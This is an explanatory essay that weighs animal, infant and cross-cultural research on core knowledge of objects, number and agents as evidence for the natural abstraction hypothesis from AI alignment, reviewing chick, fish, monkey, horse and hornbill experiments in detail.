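# Do Animals, Isolated Peoples and AI Systems Find the Same Basic Concepts? Core Knowledge as Evidence for Natural Abstractions

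## What is the claim, and why would the minds of chicks and fish bear on it?

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues use the term "core knowledge" for a small set of mental systems that work very early in life. Each system represents one kind of thing, such as objects, number, or agents (beings that move themselves and pursue goals). Human infants show signs of these systems, and so do newly hatched chicks, fish, monkeys and people in remote societies with few number words. The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. The hypothesis is that the world has compact high-level summaries that a wide variety of learners will converge on, and that these include everyday human concepts. If animals with very different brains arrive at the same few concepts as people, that looks like evidence for the hypothesis,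 and so like a reason to hope that AI systems will share the concepts that human values are about. Whether it is evidence depends on several steps, some in biology and some in mathematics and machine learning.

### Latent variables and the natural abstraction hypothesis

Both ideas concern latent variables, which are quantities that a mind or model does not observe directly but posits to explain what it does observe. Suppose a toy train runs into a cardboard tunnel and is hidden for two seconds. A person watching still has a fair idea of where it is, and uses that idea to explain the rattle moving along the tunnel, to judge when the train will come out, and to suspect a jam if it doesn't. The train's position inside the tunnel is the latent variable. A mind could also manage without this variable by storing the rule that a train appears on the right two seconds after one vanishes on the left,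 but the rule would fail for a longer tunnel. Much of the experimental work on animals is designed to tell whether an animal posits a latent variable or follows a rule of this sort.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and split it into three sub-claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of it.
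- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear illustrates the first sub-claim. It consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. Let X be all the details of the gear, Y the state of some distant part of the machine, and f(X) the angle. The claim is that P(Y | X) is approximately equal to P(Y | f(X)), so once the angle is known, the details of the atoms add almost nothing to the prediction. Wentworth's explanation relies on chaos. When balls bounce around in a box, collisions amplify even tiny uncertainties about their positions and speeds until that information is no longer useful. The total energy,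 the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, and these are the quantities that appear in the ideal gas law.

Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as a partly mathematical one that would ideally rest on theorems about which learners find which summaries. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he described abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured, and separated it from the question of how a mind is organised inside. This separation matters for animal studies because an experiment on a chick is primarily evidence about the chick, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about how the world is structured.

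Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because human values are a function of human latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about arrangements of particles. If an AI system had no variable corresponding to "person", its designers would have trouble even specifying that it should not harm people.

Wentworth planned to test convergence by training artificial learners in simulated environments and looking at what they had learned. Animals are learners that already exist. A more obvious test is to check whether current AI systems share human concepts, but those systems learn largely from text and pictures that people made, so any agreement could be a kind of copying. Animals such as guppies don't learn from that material, so they avoid this problem.

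### Core knowledge and its signature limits

The list of core systems has grown. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, counted four, for objects, agents, number and the geometry of places, with a possible fifth for social partners. Spelke (2022), in *What Babies Know*, has six: places, objects, number, the forms of living things such as plants, agents, and social beings. She is more tentative about the last three. On her account, all six sit between perception and belief. They run automatically and unconsciously, as vision does, but they represent properties that nobody can see directly (latent variables, in the vocabulary above), such as the solidity of an untouched object or the intention behind a movement.

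Three principles govern the object system. Objects move as connected wholes (cohesion), travel on unbroken paths (continuity), and affect each other's motion only when they touch (contact). Infants can follow only about three objects at once, and they rely much more on the objects' paths than on their looks. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes an experiment in which Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed 10-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that emerged in turn from opposite sides of one screen. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two, although they had noticed and remembered the difference between a duck and a shoe. Researchers often use the term "object-file system" for the system that tracks about three or four individual items at once and so represents small numbers implicitly.

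The approximate number system handles larger numbers. It estimates numerosity, which is how many items a set contains, as distinct from their total area, density or outline. Its error grows in proportion to the number. If the spread of the estimate for n items is w × n, where w is constant for each individual, then the ease of telling n from m is roughly |m − n| / (w√(n² + m²)), which depends only on the ratio of m to n. Telling 8 from 16 should therefore be as hard as telling 4 from 8, though the gap is twice as wide. In an experiment that Spelke describes, newborns matched pictures of 4 or 12 objects to sequences of 4 or 12 syllables, but failed when the numbers were 4 and 8. Six-month-olds can tell apart numbers in a 2:1 ratio.

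The agent system follows different principles. An agent can start moving unaided and act on things at a distance, and infants treat its actions as directed at goals and reasonably efficient. In one experiment, 3-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier and light up an object by touching it. After the barrier was removed, they looked longer when the hand made the same detour, which was now unnecessary. This system also has limits. Newborns attend as readily to the walking movements of a hen as to those of a human, and 3-month-olds don't know which goals people usually have, though they learn a particular person's goal quickly.

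Kinzler and Spelke call such characteristic failures signature limits, and propose to use them to recognise a system across tasks, ages, species and cultures. The clearest example comes from research on places. Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel let rats see where food lay in a rectangular room, disoriented them, and watched where they searched. The rats went by the distances and directions of the walls and ignored a white wall in otherwise black surroundings, although they could have used it to work out exactly where they were. Linda Hermer and Spelke later ran a similar experiment with 18-month-old children, who also ignored a brightly coloured wall when they were disoriented but used such landmarks easily when they were not. Many different mechanisms could lead an animal to hidden food, but fewer would ignore the most helpful clue in the room, so finding this failure in two species suggests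 that both have the same kind of system.

But a shared limit is stronger evidence of a shared system when the limit is unusual. Any estimator whose noise grows in proportion to the quantity will show a ratio limit, whatever it is made of. A shared limit also doesn't show whether two species inherited the system from a common ancestor or developed it separately.

### Testing minds without language

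The usual measure with infants is looking time. Experimenters typically repeat an event until the infant loses interest, then show outcomes, one of which should be surprising, such as a ball that rolls off the edge of a table and hovers. If infants look longer at the hovering ball, the experimenters infer that the infants expected it to fall. *The use of gaze to study cognition* describes how researchers have applied this violation-of-expectation method to animals. *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects* reports that chicks looked about a fifth longer when an object vanished unexpectedly than when its disappearance was expected, though on its own this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.078). The chicks did not look longer when an object appeared unexpectedly.

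Psychologists still disagree about what longer looking means. Some take it as a sign of specific expectations about objects and agents, while others suspect that visual features of the displays explain it. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes this dispute and adds that it is unclear how much longer looking reflects surprise and how much it reflects a wish to explore.

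Search tests require an animal to act as well as look. The experimenter hides something the animal wants and records where it goes to find it, as in the experiments with the rats. A correct search is fairly good evidence that the animal kept track of something. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the animal may have known where the thing was but been unable to stop itself from going somewhere else. Young human infants mostly cannot take these tests because they can neither crawl nor reach well.

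Researchers can test newly hatched chicks by using imprinting, a hatchling's attachment to the first conspicuous object it sees. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* describes imprinting as learning by exposure alone, with no training or reward, and a few hours are enough. The chick then tries to stay near the object, whether that is a hen or a plastic cylinder. An experimenter can hide the object, or divide several such objects between two places, and see which way the chick walks. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, explain that species that are mobile at birth are especially useful for this work because researchers can test them at once and control everything they have seen. This method, called controlled rearing, can't be used with human babies for ethical and practical reasons.

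A chick's choice of what to approach also needs interpretation. Chicks hatch with preferences for certain sizes, shapes and colours, as *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* notes, and these can sway a choice that seems to be about something else. According to *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks* (Loconsole, Tedaldi and Regolin, 2026), chicks that have imprinted on a set of objects tend to approach the larger set of familiar items, but in other conditions they go by how closely a set resembles one they have already seen. That resemblance can depend on whether the items divide symmetrically into identical groups. So a chick that chooses nine objects over five may be responding to the amount or to the arrangement.

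### The argument in five premises

With these pieces in place, the argument from animal minds to AI systems runs as follows.

1. Diverse species and human societies represent objects, number and agents.
2. They reached these variables independently.
3. They did so because of the structure of the world, and not because of shared biology.
4. AI systems will therefore reach the same variables.
5. Human values are about these variables.

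If all five premises hold, AI systems will have the variables that human values are about. They might still not share those values, because a system can represent people as agents with goals and be indifferent to whether they reach those goals. The consequences of a premise being false also depend on which premise it is. If premise 2 is false, for example, the natural abstraction hypothesis may still be true, but the animals provide much less evidence for it than one would expect from the number of species.

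Simpler explanations of the behaviour would count against premise 1. A fish that joins the larger shoal may be responding to the total area of fish in view. A chick that follows something self-propelled may be reacting to an animacy cue, a visible feature that tends to mark living things, without predicting what the thing is trying to reach. Problems with the measures also matter. If infants' long looks reflect surprise, one might expect other signs of surprise as well, but *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) reports no clear general effect of this kind in the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds.

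Premise 2 would be in doubt if the likeness were homology, meaning likeness inherited from a common ancestor, and Spelke believes it is. In her view, the core systems arose in ancestors common to humans, monkeys, rodents, birds and fish, and the same systems engage corresponding parts of the brain where researchers have looked. Core knowledge theory thus supports premise 1 but tends to undermine premise 2. The argument needs convergent evolution, in which species evolve a likeness separately. Evidence for that would be a variable shared by two lineages whose last common ancestor lacked it. People in isolated societies all belong to the same species, so they can show that a concept doesn't depend on a particular language or schooling, but hardly that it doesn't depend on human biology.

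Even separate origins would leave premise 3 open to doubt. The LessWrong essay *convergent abstraction hypothesis* (May 2026) proposes that learners may share a concept because they face similar data, pressures and limits, whether or not any other kind of learner would find it. In the essay's analogy, sharks and dolphins separately evolved nearly the same shape because both swim fast, but both also have a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like them. A learner in the same world, with other senses or at another scale, that predicted well using different variables would be the cognitive equivalent of a squid and would count against premise 3. Scale is a real concern because Kinzler and Spelke point out that cohesion, continuity and contact break down at the smallest and largest scales that science can probe. There are also mathematical results on when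 two learners must share a variable. They concern natural latents, which are variables that make separate parts of the data independent of each other and that a learner can infer from each part alone.

An AI system that predicted the physical world well without anything like objects or agents inside it would be direct evidence against premise 4. Shallow agreement between AI systems and people would be a subtler problem. The same essay recalls that image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, yet a faint pattern of noise that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple a toaster. Measuring agreement is also a problem. Researchers at MIT had suggested that the internal representations of AI models grow more alike as the models improve, but EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes how a group at the Swiss university re-examined what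 the similarity scores meant and found a more complicated picture. The word "therefore" in the premise also matters, because a model that learned the concept of an agent from human writing would have the right variable for a reason unrelated to chicks.

Premise 5 would fail if the things people care about most need concepts that none of the three systems supplies. Kinzler and Spelke do cite evidence that representations of goal-directed action guide adults' moral intuitions. But the agent system Spelke describes covers what people do to objects and leaves out most of what they do with one another. Infants younger than about ten months show little grasp of cooperation or shared attention. If promises, fairness or friendship cannot be built from objects, numbers and agents, a learner could have all three and still lack much of what human values are about.

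## Which animals expect hidden objects to persist?

Object permanence means treating an object that is out of sight as still existing in a definite place. Psychologists have looked for it in apes, monkeys, dogs, cats, dolphins, goats, horses, parrots, crows, chicks and fish, so it is a good place to start testing the first premise. Two-day-old chicks search for a hidden companion, and many birds and mammals can find food that they watched disappear. Fewer species can find food that moved after it disappeared, and the evidence from fish is limited.

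### What the three principles predict

*Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, 1994) explored the thesis that knowledge of certain constraints on objects guides the earliest physical reasoning, and that later common sense develops around the same constraints. Under the three relevant here, objects are connected wholes (cohesion), move on unbroken paths (continuity) and influence each other only when they touch (contact). Each constraint leads to different expectations about objects that are partly or wholly hidden.

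If a board hides the middle of a stick and the two visible ends move together, an observer who relies on cohesion will take them for one stick. Continuity implies that a ball is still behind a screen if it rolled there and has not come out. The ball cannot reach a second screen without crossing the gap, and if it keeps its size, it cannot be behind a screen too small to cover it. The contact principle implies that a ball at rest behind a screen should stay there until something touches it, and that a ball under a cup should move with the cup when someone slides it.

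An animal could pass many tests of whether it expects hidden objects to persist by simply going back to where it last saw the object. This last-place rule requires memory but no idea of where the object is now, and it works as long as the object stays where it vanished. Experiments are therefore more informative when the rule gives no answer or the wrong one.

### Chicks in front of two screens

Chicks can recognise partly covered objects, a finding that bears on cohesion. Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) used imprinting to show this in *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, the first such demonstration in a bird. Earlier studies, which trained animals to tell stimuli apart, had suggested that animals attend mostly to parts and features rather than whole objects.

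In the usual test with a fully hidden object, a chick grows up alone with a small red ball hanging in its cage and imprints on it. On the fifth day the experimenter pulls the ball on a thread behind a cardboard screen, and repeats this until the chick promptly follows and finds it. Two hours later the chick sits in a glass cage facing two identical screens and watches the ball disappear behind one of them. After a delay the experimenter opens the cage. In one experiment with 52 chicks, in which different groups waited for different times, the chicks chose the right screen more often than chance after waits of up to three minutes, but chose at random after four. Giving the two screens different colours and patterns did not help, so the chicks were apparently relying on position. When an opaque board blocked their view of the screens during the wait, they did better than chance after one minute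 but not after two.

Three minutes is a long time for a five-day-old bird, but the last-place rule explains all of this.

In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised each chick alone with a small object and let it practise rejoining the object behind either of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chick then faced two screens that differed in slant, height or width. Only one could have hidden the object, because the other lay too flat, or was too low or too narrow. The chicks consistently went to the one that could have hidden it. They could not have chosen that screen just by remembering where the object vanished. They needed to retain something about the object's size and compare it with a screen they could see, which is close to what positing a hidden object means.

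In the height and width versions, the screen that could hide the object is also the bigger one, so a chick that simply liked big screens would make the same choice. The result is therefore fully convincing only alongside a test of chicks with no missing object to find. The chicks also had some practice with screens, which might have helped them. But the practice screens were identical, so the chicks learned nothing from them about which shapes can hide what, and chicks that had never touched or pecked the object did just as well. Practice may not even be necessary. The LessWrong post *woods new preprint on object permanence* describes an experiment in which all eight chicks that had never seen anything go out of sight still stayed nearer the correct screen.

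Moving the objects after hiding them is another way to exclude the last-place rule. In *Arithmetic in newborn chicks*, the researchers made two sets of imprinting objects disappear behind two screens, then moved some of the objects from one screen to the other, one at a time and in plain view. Versace and Vallortigara give the starting sets as four and one. If one object moves from the larger set to the smaller, three are behind the first screen and two behind the second, although the last object to disappear went behind the second. The chicks went to the screen that hid more objects at the end, regardless of the direction of the first and last movements. Whether they went by number or by total amount, they were keeping track of what was behind both screens and updating that record as objects moved.

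According to the review *Thinking chickens*, chicks have trouble predicting where a ball will come to rest from the direction it was moving before it went out of sight. This failure doesn't contradict the three principles, since none of them covers how far a ball keeps rolling or whether it holds its course, but it means a chick's estimate of a hidden ball's position can be rough.

### The detour box

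An animal can also lose sight of an object by moving. In *Object and spatial representations in detour problems by chicks*, Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) put two-day-old chicks in a corridor with a small barred window at one end, through which they could see a red cylinder like the one they had grown up with. The only ways out were openings halfway along each side, so a chick had to turn away from the cylinder to get nearer to it. Outside each opening were two compartments, one towards the cylinder and one away from it, and neither contained any cue to the cylinder's location.

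Five of the 25 chicks did not leave the corridor in the ten minutes allowed. Of the other 20, 18 chose a compartment on the cylinder's side. In a second experiment, nine of the ten chicks that left the corridor chose correctly on their first attempt, and over six trials each, the ten made only eight wrong visits out of 60. Most of them left sometimes by the right and sometimes by the left, so they had not learned to always turn the same way.

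The chicks could still have relied on a rule such as "if you turned right to get out, turn right again". Regolin and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, but argued that any such mechanism seems to imply some idea that the goal still exists. That argument now looks weak. *A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes* (Sovrano, Baratti and Potrich, 2018) describes a study in which other researchers evolved simple robots that steered by proximity sensors. The robots had no internal representation of the goal, yet did about as well as the chicks. Chicks may be doing something cleverer than the robots, as Sovrano and colleagues point out, but success in the detour box is poor evidence of it.

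This matters for fish, because the detour box is the best result they have. Sovrano and colleagues built an underwater version and used a group of four fish of the same species, in a neighbouring tank, as the goal. They tested 149 adults. On the first choice 104 of them, or 70%, entered a compartment on the goal's side, compared with 27 of the 30 chicks in the two earlier experiments. The species varied:

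| Species | Correct first choices |
|---|---|
| Angelfish | 26 of 30 |
| Redtail splitfins | 28 of 39 |
| Goldfish | 26 of 39 |
| Zebrafish | 24 of 41 |

The zebrafish figure is within the range expected from guessing. Over all four trials, the species did not differ reliably from one another, and together they did clearly better than chance.

Fish do worse when experimenters hide something in front of them. In Guadagno and Triki (2024), *Executive functions and brain morphology of male and female dominant and subordinate cichlid fish*, cichlids watched a coloured plastic chip move behind the left or right half of a screen. They could go and look for it within ten seconds of its disappearance, and were rewarded with krill if they found it. The 31 fish had 16 trials each and scored no better than chance. Guadagno and Triki count this as the third test of object permanence in fish, and put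 the usual score at about 50%. Only guppies bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, did better, at 60%.

The cichlids could have passed this test using only the last-place rule, so they failed at something simpler than object permanence. They may have lacked interest or had a poor short-term memory for chips. The chips were also an odd target, because the same fish had just been through a learning test in which the rewarded colour switched from one chip to the other. How well an animal searches can depend heavily on what it is looking for. In an older experiment that Regolin and colleagues mention, six-day-old chicks watched a mealworm go behind one of two screens and did not reliably pick the right one at first, though much younger chicks search well for an imprinted companion. A fairer test for fish would hide a group of companions behind one of two screens.

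The present evidence from fish adds little support for the first premise. Adult fish, with a lifetime of experience, succeeded less often in the detour box than chicks did, and robots without representations can pass the same task. No result in fish is comparable to the chicks' choice of the screen that could hide the object.

### Objects that move while they are hidden

Most work on mammals and on other birds uses a scale from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided the development of object permanence in infants into six stages. At stage 4, between about eight and 12 months, infants search for a covered object, but if they have found it in one place and then see it moved to another, they search the first place again. By stage 5 they can follow any number of moves they see, called visible displacements. At stage 6, from about 18 months, they can also work out moves they did not see,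 called invisible displacements, such as when the object travels inside a container.

One way to test invisible displacement is to put food under one of two cups and then move the cups. *Where's the cookie?* (Majecka and Pietraszewski, 2018) reports this test with 19 monkeys of ten species in Polish zoos. The cups started at the second and fourth of four evenly spaced positions, and the experimenter moved both at once in one of five ways. Each monkey saw each pattern four times, with the food under each cup twice. The paper compares the monkeys' scores with those of 20 dogs and eight great apes that Rooijakkers and colleagues had tested the same way in 2009.

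If an animal using the last-place rule picks the cup nearest to where the food vanished, and guesses when the two cups are equally near, the rule gives a prediction for each pattern. The table shows that prediction next to the average number of correct choices out of four. Guessing alone would average 2 in every row.

| How the cups move | Last-place rule | Dogs | Monkeys | Apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
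| Same direction, both to new positions | 3 | 2.85 | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| Same direction, one into the other's old position | 2 | 2.30 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Paths cross, both to new positions | 1 | 1.85 | 3.21 | 3.88 |
| Paths cross, one into the other's old position | 0 | 1.65 | 2.84 | 3.75 |
| Full swap | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.63 |

The dogs' scores fall in the same order as the rule's. On the full swap they did much worse than guessing, so they were favoring the wrong cup. They seem to partly guess and partly go back to the old place. The monkeys' and apes' scores do not fit the rule at all. When the monkeys could not see where the food went, their scores dropped in every pattern, so they were unlikely to be using smell or hints from the experimenter. Individuals differed a good deal. One lion-tailed macaque was right on all 20 trials, and another found the food only once in four full swaps.

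But a monkey can pass this test without reasoning about the hidden food. The cup covering the food stays in view, so the monkey only has to keep its attention on that cup and follow it, which is still more than the last-place rule requires.

Horses seem unable to do even that, at least when two containers swap places. In *Horses Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks in an Object Permanence Paradigm*, Trösch, Flamand and colleagues (2020) let 16 mares watch food go into one of two or three buckets. The mares touched the right bucket first on 62% of trials with two buckets, and on 49% with three, where chance is 33%. When the experimenter swapped two buckets after hiding the food, the score was 56%, not reliably above chance. Unlike the dogs, the horses weren't drawn to where the food had been hidden, and seem to have lost track of it.

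A second group had much more training before the first test, averaging 71 short sessions with transparent cups, and the experimenter worked from inside a hut so that the horses couldn't take cues from her. These horses reached 87% with two cups and 70% with three. Only three went on to an easier displacement test, in which one cup moved to a neighbouring place and left a gap behind it. The results of one mare, Uppsala, were almost exactly what the last-place rule predicts. She was right on all 12 trials in which the empty cup moved, and on 11 of 12 in which the cup with the food moved towards the middle. When it moved outwards from the middle, so that both cups ended up equally far from the gap, she was right on seven of 12.

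The results of another mare, Ukraine, are harder to explain. She was right on 23 of 24 trials in which the food moved and nine of 12 in which the empty cup moved. Trösch and colleagues suggest that she always chose the cup that had moved, but she would then have been wrong every time the empty cup moved. She may have been tracking the food, or she may have chosen the cup nearest the food's original position and, when both were equally near, the one that had moved. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because no trial put an empty cup where the food had been.

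A stricter test separates the food from the container it was hidden in. In *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks*, Yao and Garcia-Pelegrin (2024) put food under a small cup, moved the small cup to one of three places and set a bigger cup over it. The experimenter then tipped the food out under the bigger cup, hiding the movement with one hand, and showed the bird that the small cup was empty. The bird can't find the food by following the small cup or by searching where it last saw the food, so it has to infer where the food was left.

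All six hornbills passed every test in which they could see the food move, and three of them also passed this one. Those three then passed a version with an extra move, scoring 11, 11 and 12 out of 12 in their first session. But they may not have understood the task from the start. In the first session of the simpler version, the six birds averaged 5.3 correct out of 12, when guessing would give 4, and two of the three that passed needed three and five sessions. Yao and Garcia-Pelegrin found no general improvement over trials and take this as evidence against learning. However, a bird that had learned to choose the big cup where the small one last stopped would pass both versions.

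The three successful hornbills had all bred before, and the three that failed had not. Breeding experience could matter because a breeding female seals herself into a tree hole and the male feeds her for months through a narrow slit, often without seeing her. But the three that failed had also fallen from their nests as fledglings, and with only six birds the pattern could easily be chance.

Researchers don't agree on which other species pass. Yao and Garcia-Pelegrin hold that great apes are the only primates with compelling evidence, and that hornbills are the first birds outside the parrot and crow families to pass. Trösch and colleagues list pigeons and goats as passing too, along with some primates, and put rhesus monkeys, dolphins, dogs and cats among the species that succeed only when they see the object move. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. A test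 in which cups are moved around requires far less memory and attention than the emptied-cup test, as Trösch and colleagues note, so the Polish monkeys could pass the first and other monkeys fail the second without contradiction.

The divide between visible and invisible displacement complicates the question of shared concepts. If a horse tracks where an object vanished but not where it must have gone since, it shares with people a narrower variable than "where the object is". The two variables match while the buckets in a stable stay put but differ once someone moves the one hiding the object. There is good evidence that great apes use the wider variable and some evidence that crows and parrots do. The chicks' choice of screens also points towards it, but not every sighted vertebrate seems to use it.

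Age affects the results as well. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026), in *Development of cognition in corvids*, reviewed 20 years of research on young birds of the crow family. Researchers have followed the development of object permanence in seven species, including ravens, jackdaws, carrion crows and Eurasian jays, though two of the samples had only five birds. The tasks get progressively harder, from following a moving object, to uncovering half-hidden and fully hidden ones, to finding an object that is moved several times out of sight. Several species reach stage 6, but not all of them passed one of the hardest tasks. Because the species mature at different speeds, Miller and colleagues compared them by dividing the age at which the birds passed each task by the usual age of leaving the nest. Across all the abilities in the review, 20 of the 33 papers that identified a pattern with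 age reported improvement, and four reported decline.

Some of that growth may be in physical ability rather than in understanding of objects. Miller and colleagues list better motor skills among the marks of stage 5, and a young crow has to lift or push aside a cover, whereas a two-day-old chick only has to walk. Human infants' results also vary by test. Piaget's infants did not search for covered objects before about eight months, but later research that Sovrano and colleagues cite found that five-month-olds already expect a hidden object to continue to exist.

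## Do chicks, fish and monkeys represent number, or only amount?

When experimenters moved red objects between two screens, the chicks may have been tracking either the number of objects behind each screen or the total amount of red. The two usually go together, since three identical balls have more surface than two. But number and total amount are different latent variables. Cutting a slice of apple in half doubles the number of pieces without changing the amount of apple, and a shoal that swims further away fills less of a fish's view but has the same number of members. A learner that represented only amount would usually agree with people about which of two groups has more objects, but not when comparing three large objects with five small ones. If animals track only amount, their behavior is not evidence that different minds converge on number.

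Trained monkeys, archerfish and zebrafish can choose by number when experimenters make the other cues unreliable, and chicks can do it when one number is double the other. It is less clear whether animals rely on number without being trained to.

### Two systems with different limits

Rugani, Loconsole and Regolin put the limit of the object-file system at three items for children and chicks and four for adult monkeys in *A strategy to improve arithmetical performance in four day-old domestic chicks* (2017). Such a limit can cause failures that don't depend on ratio. In one experiment, rhesus monkeys watched an experimenter put pieces of apple into two opaque containers, one piece at a time, and then approached one. They chose the container with more pieces when the choice was one against two, two against three, three against four or three against five, but failed with four against five and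 three against six. Three against six has the same ratio as one against two, so the ratio can't explain that failure. The success with three against five is odd, though, because five is also above the monkeys' limit of four.

Rugani and colleagues found a similar sign in chicks. Four-day-old chicks watched three familiar objects go behind one panel and four behind another. When the objects went one by one, the chicks chose the larger set on 54% of trials, no better than guessing. When the objects went in small groups, two and one against two and two, different chicks chose the larger set on 65% of trials. Grouping also helps people hold more items in working memory, so the result suggests the chicks were tracking the objects individually. Chicks also get past the limit when each object has its own distinctive features, according to Lemaire, Rugani and colleagues (2020), in *Response of male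 and female domestic chicks to change in the number*.

The approximate number system has no upper limit, but its estimates spread out in proportion to the number, with a standard deviation of w × n for n items. The constant w is called the Weber fraction. In the standard model, which *Are there rapid feedback effects on Approximate Number System acuity?* sets out, an animal picks whichever set gives the larger estimate, and its chance of being right is

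P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)) )

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose w is 0.25 and the sets have 8 and 12 items. The two estimates have standard deviations of 2 and 3, so their difference averages 4, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. The animal chooses wrongly only when the difference is below zero, which is 1.11 standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 87% of the time. With 16 and 24 items, the average difference and its standard deviation both double, so accuracy stays at about 87%. With 20 and 24 items, which differ by 4 just as 8 and 12 do, accuracy falls to about 70%. Accuracy therefore depends on the ratio between the two numbers, a pattern known as Weber's law.

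Another version of the model puts the estimates on a logarithmic scale with a constant spread. *Measuring acuity of the approximate number system reliably and validly* notes that the two versions almost always predict the same accuracy, but *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* reports that the version given here fails to account for accuracy and response times together. The value of w also depends on the test. In *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* (2018), a meta-analysis of 68 studies, Guillaume and Van Rinsveld found values for young adults from under 10% to over 60%. By the formula, a person with a w of 10% would tell 8 from 12 almost perfectly, while a person with a w of 60% would be right about 68% of the time. Comparing the Weber fractions of two species therefore means little unless both took the same test.

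### Why one pair of pictures cannot settle it

Suppose an animal must choose between pictures of five and ten dots. If all the dots are the same size, the ten have twice the total area and twice the total outline. An experimenter can shrink the ten dots until the total areas match, but their total outline will still be about 1.4 times as long. If the experimenter shrinks them further until the outlines match, the ten will have only half the area. In both cases the larger set has smaller dots, so the animal could use dot size as a cue. Density and spread can't both be matched either, because ten dots in the same space are more crowded, and ten equally crowded dots take up more space.

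Researchers therefore match the sets on different features in different trials. An animal that relies on total area should do well when the set with more items also has more area, guess when the areas are equal, and tend to be wrong when that set has less area. If an animal does equally well on every kind of trial, number is the most likely explanation.

A less obvious cue is spatial frequency, roughly how quickly light and dark alternate across a picture, which often increases with the number of dots. Honeybees seem to use it to tell numbers apart, according to *Looks like home* (Adam, Zanon and colleagues, 2024), so other animals need to be tested for this too.

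Researchers disagree sharply about whether chicks represent number. In one experiment, chicks that had learned to find food behind a screen with five dots tended to go left when they faced two screens with two dots each, and right when each screen had eight. The researchers took this as a sign of an innate number sense. Shaki and Fischer (2015), in *Newborn chicks need no number tricks*, objected that every control condition had left at least one other feature free to vary with number. Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2016), in *Response*, replied that one condition had controlled the shape, size and colour of the elements, and another had controlled their total area and the space they occupied. This is good evidence against the chicks having used a single cue throughout. They could still have switched to whatever cue was left in each condition, but that would require several measures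 of amount and some way of choosing among them, which is a more complicated explanation than a sense of number.

### Chicks

In the arithmetic experiments, imprinted chicks chose three hidden objects over two even when the total areas or outlines matched. With larger sets, chicks preferred the greater number only when all the squares were the same size. In *Summation of large numerousness by newborn chicks* (2011), Rugani, Regolin and Vallortigara tested chicks that had grown up with five red squares. The chicks watched six squares go behind one screen and nine behind another, one at a time. When all the squares were the same size, ten chicks chose the nine on 67% of trials. Eight other chicks chose at random after the experimenters enlarged the squares in the set of six to match the total area or outline of the nine. Tests with five squares against ten gave the same pattern.

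The chicks might still have noticed the difference in number. They like to join bigger objects as well as bigger groups, and in the control conditions the smaller group had the bigger squares, so the two preferences could have cancelled out. Rugani and colleagues tried to make big squares less attractive by raising chicks with squares of various sizes, but these chicks showed no preference between five and ten either. The simplest explanation is that the chicks were adding up area or outline as the squares went past, but some control groups had so few chicks that a weak preference for number could have gone unnoticed.

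Two years later the same researchers got a clearer result by using food. Rugani, Vallortigara and Regolin (2013), in *Numerical Abstraction in Young Domestic Chicks (Gallus gallus)*, raised chicks in cages with four screens that showed shapes of mixed colours, forms and sizes. For some chicks, food was always behind the screens with five shapes and never behind those with ten, and for others it was the reverse. On the third day, each chick saw pictures of new shapes. The chicks spent about 65% of their time near the two pictures showing the number that had gone with food. They did about equally well whether the sizes were random, the total areas matched or the total outline lengths matched. With 10 against 20 the figure was 63%, but with 6 against 9 the chicks had no preference.

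This is the best evidence that chicks represent larger numbers. Half of them had to approach the smaller number, so a preference for more of anything would not have helped them. The chicks succeeded with 20 shapes but failed with nine when the ratio was harder, as Weber's law predicts. They may still have used density as a cue, since the cards were all the same size and ten shapes would generally be more crowded than five. The results may differ from those of 2011 because of the objects used. Total area is a useful cue when the objects are identical squares, but when the shapes keep changing, number is one of the few things that stay the same.

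Those chicks had seen plenty of objects before the test, but in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024) tested chicks that had hatched in the dark and seen nothing. Each chick could approach either of two screens on which groups of dots flashed for a second at a time. One screen always showed 4 dots or always showed 12, and the other switched between 4 and 12. The size, outline, density and spread of the dots varied on both. The 45 females spent about two-thirds of their time near the constant number, and the 41 males spent about two-thirds of theirs near the changing one. Male chicks are generally more drawn to novelty, and the researchers had predicted this difference.

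An animal that noticed only changes in size or density would have seen change on both screens, so the chicks seem to have noticed the change in number. This argument depends on the other features varying by the same amount on both screens, as Lorenzi and colleagues hold that they did. But some of the displays kept dot size fixed, which means that going from 4 dots to 12 triples their total area. The screen with the changing number may therefore have varied more in area too. The effects were also modest, and the one for males only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

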